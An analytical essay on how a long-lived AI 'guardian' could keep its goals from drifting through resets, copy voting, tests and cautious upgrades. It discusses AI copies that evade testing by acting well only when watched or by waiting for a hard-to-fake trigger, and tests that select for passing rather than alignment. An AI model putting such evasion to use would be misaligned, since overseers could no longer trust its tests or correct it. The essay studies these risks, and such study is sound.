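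States have fallen because foreign armies invaded, leaders died, new technology favoured new values or their own soldiers rebelled, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only 12 years. Forethought argues that none of this need happen to an institution that has no equal and whose loyal AIs do all the essential work and never age. If such an institution also wanted to stay in power, only three outside causes could end it: a stronger alien civilisation, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, or a physical event that affects the whole universe. The main doubt is whether human opponents could end it by hacking, because one attack on a highly centralised system might do damage everywhere at once.

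Leaving aliens aside, Forethought thinks it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. It is less sure that the AIs would keep their goals than that they would keep their data, and admits it cannot rule out every source of drift.

### How learning can change a goal

Error correction makes sure the guardian's program runs correctly, but a correctly running program can still change the guardian's goals. The guardian has to go on learning, if only to keep track of the people it protects. If its goals are in a separate file that learning never changes, it can preserve them by keeping enough copies of the file. Human values, however, seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, any of which experience can change.

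If the guardian's mind works like this, almost anything it learns might shift its goals slightly. Salib counts retraining on new data as one way an AI can become its own successor. A guardian that learns by adjusting its parameters does this a little at a time.

Even a goal that never changes can stop making sense. An essay in the magazine Palladium gives the example of liberty, which had a clearer meaning in eighteenth-century America than it does now, partly because of its own success. A guardian meant to protect people might do so well that some of them choose to live as a thousand copies. It would then have to decide whether deleting one copy kills anyone, and its original goal might not settle the question.

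Forethought's main defence is to give little power to any AI that has learned a lot since its last test. AIs with routine jobs return to a tested earlier state as often as possible. For an important decision, the institution wakes several copies of the original mind, gives each the evidence in a different order, and sees whether they agree. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a Forethought paper, compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. If the copies are conscious, constantly resetting them could be a serious wrong, and the guardian would have to count that among the harms of waiting.

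These checks are easier when capability is fixed. An AI no more capable than its testers is unlikely to spot a flaw in a test that they have missed, so it can't easily tell when it is being watched and behave well only then. The guardian loses this advantage as soon as it tests a successor more intelligent than itself.

The checks could still miss a copy whose goals had drifted, because it could wait to act until it saw a signal that is easy to recognise but hard for testers to fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. Forethought therefore proposes supervising any copy that meets something the tests never covered.

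Suppose eleven copies vote on every important decision, each has a 1% chance of drifting in a given year, and the guardian resets them all each year. The chance that six or more drift in the same year is then about 4 in 10 billion. If the upgrade risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait in Binder's model is about 185 years. Now suppose that one drift in a thousand has a cause that changes every copy in the same way. This adds a hazard of 1 in 100,000 a year, however many copies vote, and the best wait falls to 85 years.

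Wei Dai described such a cause in the discussion of the Forethought report. In the example, a civilisation's AIs want to create as much happiness as possible, and one of them finds an argument that a new design of happy mind is twice as efficient as the old one. The argument is wrong, but all the AIs find it convincing because they have the same blind spot. They all agree to fill their part of the universe with something that isn't what they wanted.

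Finnveden replied that the AIs could repeat their reasoning under many conditions and have many different AIs review it. He thinks a competent, open-minded civilisation would probably get the answer right eventually. A guardian could also keep a few minds of different designs, so that they wouldn't all have the same blind spots, but it would then have to get the goals of each design right.

Tests can also become less reliable with repeated use. A Redwood Research blog post written with Westover and Khandelwal hypothesizes that selecting AIs that look aligned on a fixed set of unreliable tests prevents drift only for a while. If a guardian discards every copy that fails a test, the copies it keeps will increasingly be good at passing that test, whether or not their goals have drifted. Resetting a copy to the original is safer than choosing among changed copies, because it doesn't depend on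 the test.

An upgrade could permanently stop this kind of drift if the successor kept its goals in a separate file. But to write that file, the guardian would have to extract its goals from the rest of its mind without losing anything, which is a large part of why aligning a successor is hard. If it made a mistake, it could lose as much of those goals in a day as it might have lost to drift over centuries.

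### Precautions that slow the research

The safest way to wait would be to think as little as possible. Forethought suggests that an institution very afraid of drift could ban philosophy, or use simple AIs to recognise troublesome arguments and keep everyone else away from them. It could even stop all technological change. Forethought is especially confident that an institution could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because that would be compatible with complete stagnation.

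But a guardian that stagnated would never align its successor. It has to think hard about what its goals mean and how they would apply to a very different mind, and these questions are the most likely to change its goals. When drift is the main hazard, the outcome in Binder's model depends on the ratio of the rate of drift to the speed of research, so precautions help only if they reduce drift by a larger factor than they slow research.

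One of Forethought's suggestions might achieve this. When AIs spend a long time on a subject, copies of them that have spent much less time on it would have to approve each new idea. A guardian could let its researchers think about anything, give them no power, and reset them at the end of each project. Only their results would reach the copies in charge. A persuasive enough result might still change the goals of the copies in charge, but they would see far fewer such ideas than the researchers did.

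### Competition inside the guardian

Even without rivals, a guardian may have parts that compete with each other. Some will watch the sky, some will run hospitals and others will inspect computers, and all of them will have uses for more machines. If the guardian gives extra machines to whichever parts have recently achieved the most, and copies their methods elsewhere, parts that favour their own growth slightly too much will tend to gain. If they start with a millionth of the guardian's resources and grow 1% a year faster than the rest, they will have half the resources after about 1,400 years. With an advantage of only 0.1% a year, they will need about 14,000 years, which is still less than the longest wait calculated earlier.

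The Palladium essay argues that no singleton can stay unified and that "taking over the world is fatal." It says that minds and states hold together only against outside resistance, so an agency that ruled everything would split into factions. The essay also cites Gödel's incompleteness theorems and related results, which limit what a consistent system can prove about itself. It adds that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent twenty years trying and failing to find a design that would provably keep its values.

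The theorems show that a guardian couldn't prove everything it would like to know about itself, but it could be stable without those proofs. The comparison with states is also weaker than it looks, because ministers and generals have their own careers and families, while copies of one mind could all want the same thing.

They might not, however, if each copy wanted to be the one protecting people. Salib thinks AIs will usually have self-referential goals like this, because training works much better when it rewards an AI for what it does itself than for what anyone does.

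Resets would prevent most of this internal evolution. If every new part started as a copy of the original, a part that had grown too fast couldn't pass anything on. But a guardian that suppressed all competition among its parts might decay instead.

Robin Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* raises the possibility that a world government would decay over time. Large software systems build up so many connections between their parts that they become more and more expensive to change, until their owners scrap them and start again. Legal systems also grow more tangled, empires fall, and industries with very few firms innovate less than those with many. Hanson leaves open whether a world government would decay in a similar way or keep renewing itself like a competitive industry.

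In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson proposes that systems that adapt to one setting generally become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He reports that the computer scientist Daniel Lemire offered the open-source software that runs the internet as a counterexample. Many independent people work on that software, so it doesn't show that a single agency could do as well.

Even so, rot need not be fatal. Hanson notes that older firms grow more slowly but are no more likely to die than young ones. A guardian can safely grow slowly if nobody else is growing faster. Unlike an empire, it can also start again from a clean copy of its younger self. The copy would have to learn about the present world and might collect the same clutter again, but the guardian could repeat the process.

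An upgrade would also clear out the clutter but make internal competition more dangerous, because whichever part designed the successor could end up controlling everything. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum post, argues that among competing agents that can improve themselves, selection favours goals that involve becoming more intelligent. If this applies to a guardian's parts, those that most want an upgrade will tend to gain influence during the wait. The guardian might then hurry even though nothing outside it had changed.

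### A problem it can't solve

While the guardian's abilities stay fixed, its task may grow. An economy that grows by 1% a year will be about 20,000 times larger in 1,000 years. More copies of the guardian could probably handle most of the extra work, but a few of the new problems might be too hard for any number of copies to solve.

A more capable successor is the obvious solution, but the guardian doesn't have to switch it on in advance. It could keep its best design in reserve and use it only when it meets a problem that would otherwise destroy everything. Suppose the chance of such a problem is 1 in 1,000 each year, and the risk from upgrading starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Without a reserve, the best plan in Binder's model is to upgrade after 39 years, with a 4.8% overall chance of failure.

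A guardian with a reserve fails only if the emergency comes and the successor then turns out to have the wrong goals. The later the emergency comes, the safer the successor will be. Averaging over all the times when it might come gives

chance of failure = p₀ × h/(h + g)

With the numbers above (p₀ = 50%, h = 0.1% and g = 10%), the chance of failure is about 0.5%, roughly a tenth of the chance without the reserve. On safety grounds, the guardian should then upgrade only when it has to, because every year without trouble makes the reserve safer.

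This result depends on generous assumptions. The guardian must recognise that it cannot solve the problem in time to switch on the successor, and the successor must be able to solve it. A slow decline in the climate might give centuries of warning, but a computer virus might give none. One of the guardian's parts could also be tempted to switch on the successor early. Still, a design in storage should be much less dangerous than a running successor, and even an imperfect reserve would let the guardian wait longer.

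### A flaw from the beginning

Everything that protects the guardian's goals also protects any mistakes in them. If someone had built a guardian in 1700, when slavery was legal in much of the world, and given it the moral views of the time, some of its copies might have concluded over the next century that slavery was wrong. The original mind, when it woke to judge them, could have decided that they had broken a rule it never wanted to give up, and reset them. Forethought acknowledges that its methods can block changes that come from learning and reflection as well as changes that nobody wants.

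Human societies lose some of their old mistakes when the people who hold them die. The later Forethought essay mentions Max Planck's view that science usually advances when older scientists die and people with better ideas replace them. It suggests that moral progress may also need new minds that don't simply copy the prevailing views. A guardian doesn't die, and if it designs its successor to share its views exactly, the successor will inherit its mistakes. Some preferences are also hard to revise because they include a desire to keep them. An AI that wants to obey a certain teacher, and wants to go on wanting this, has little reason to reconsider.

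A successor perfectly aligned to the guardian's flawed goals would pursue them with more power. It might be wise enough to notice the mistake, but the guardian would have tried to stop it from acting on this. A successor designed to keep questioning its goals would be more likely to correct the flawed ones, but also more likely to lose the good ones.

Looking for the flaw before the upgrade would be safer, and a long wait gives people time to look. Forethought suggests that an institution could resist all changes except those made through a few processes it approves of, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. People could correct a guardian that worked this way, but a mistaken or manipulated majority could also corrupt it. The flaw does harm every year until somebody finds it, and the guardian can't count that harm among the downsides of delay because it hasn't detected anything wrong.

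### A ladder of improvements

A guardian's capability can be only roughly fixed, since it could not work for centuries without replacing machines or learning new facts. The table lists possible improvements, starting with those that change the guardian's mind least.

| Improvement | What could go wrong | Whether an unchanged copy could check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to machines and data | A copying error | Yes, by comparing it with other copies |
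| New facts in a library | A convincing falsehood, or a fact that makes a goal ambiguous | Usually, by studying the same evidence separately |
| New skills that alter the guardian's parameters | A shift in its goals | Usually, with repeated tests |
| More hardware, or faster running | New priorities, and more thinking in which to drift | Yes, if the checkers have the same hardware |
| More copies | Rivalry, or group behaviour that no copy intends | Each copy, but perhaps not the whole group |
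| A redesigned mind | Wrong goals and a better ability to hide them | Only if the new mind is not much more capable |

Faster hardware may not be harmless, because it could cause the change in priorities that Salib warns about. A guardian that ran much faster might lose patience with people because they would seem to take years to finish a sentence. But it could speed up its checkers too, so that they had time to follow its thinking.

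Extra copies of a guardian can make it harder to check, even if they all have the same mind. Salib points out that governments and corporations often behave in ways that differ from the goals of the people in them. Testing copies one at a time wouldn't reveal such a mismatch, because it depends on how the copies interact. The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of copies, from about 500,000 pairs for a thousand copies to about 500 billion for a million. Salib also notes that millions of human-level AIs could together act like a superintelligence if people let them coordinate freely. Enough copies of a guardian might similarly amount to a successor that nobody designed.

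The problem the guardian wanted to postpone therefore begins quite low on the ladder, as soon as learning changes the guardian's parameters. It is manageable at that level, because an unchanged copy can notice a shift in goals and reverse it. It becomes serious when unchanged copies no longer understand the improved version well enough to overrule it, because the guardian then has to get the change right the first time. A large group of copies could reach that point before the guardian redesigns anything.

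A guardian can go a little further by making each new system only slightly more capable than its testers. Forethought describes having several testers, with more processing power, check each of the stronger system's decisions. But if each improved system then tests the next, a small mistake can grow from one version to the next. The guardian can avoid this by having the original mind judge every step, but it then has to stop at the last version the original can understand.
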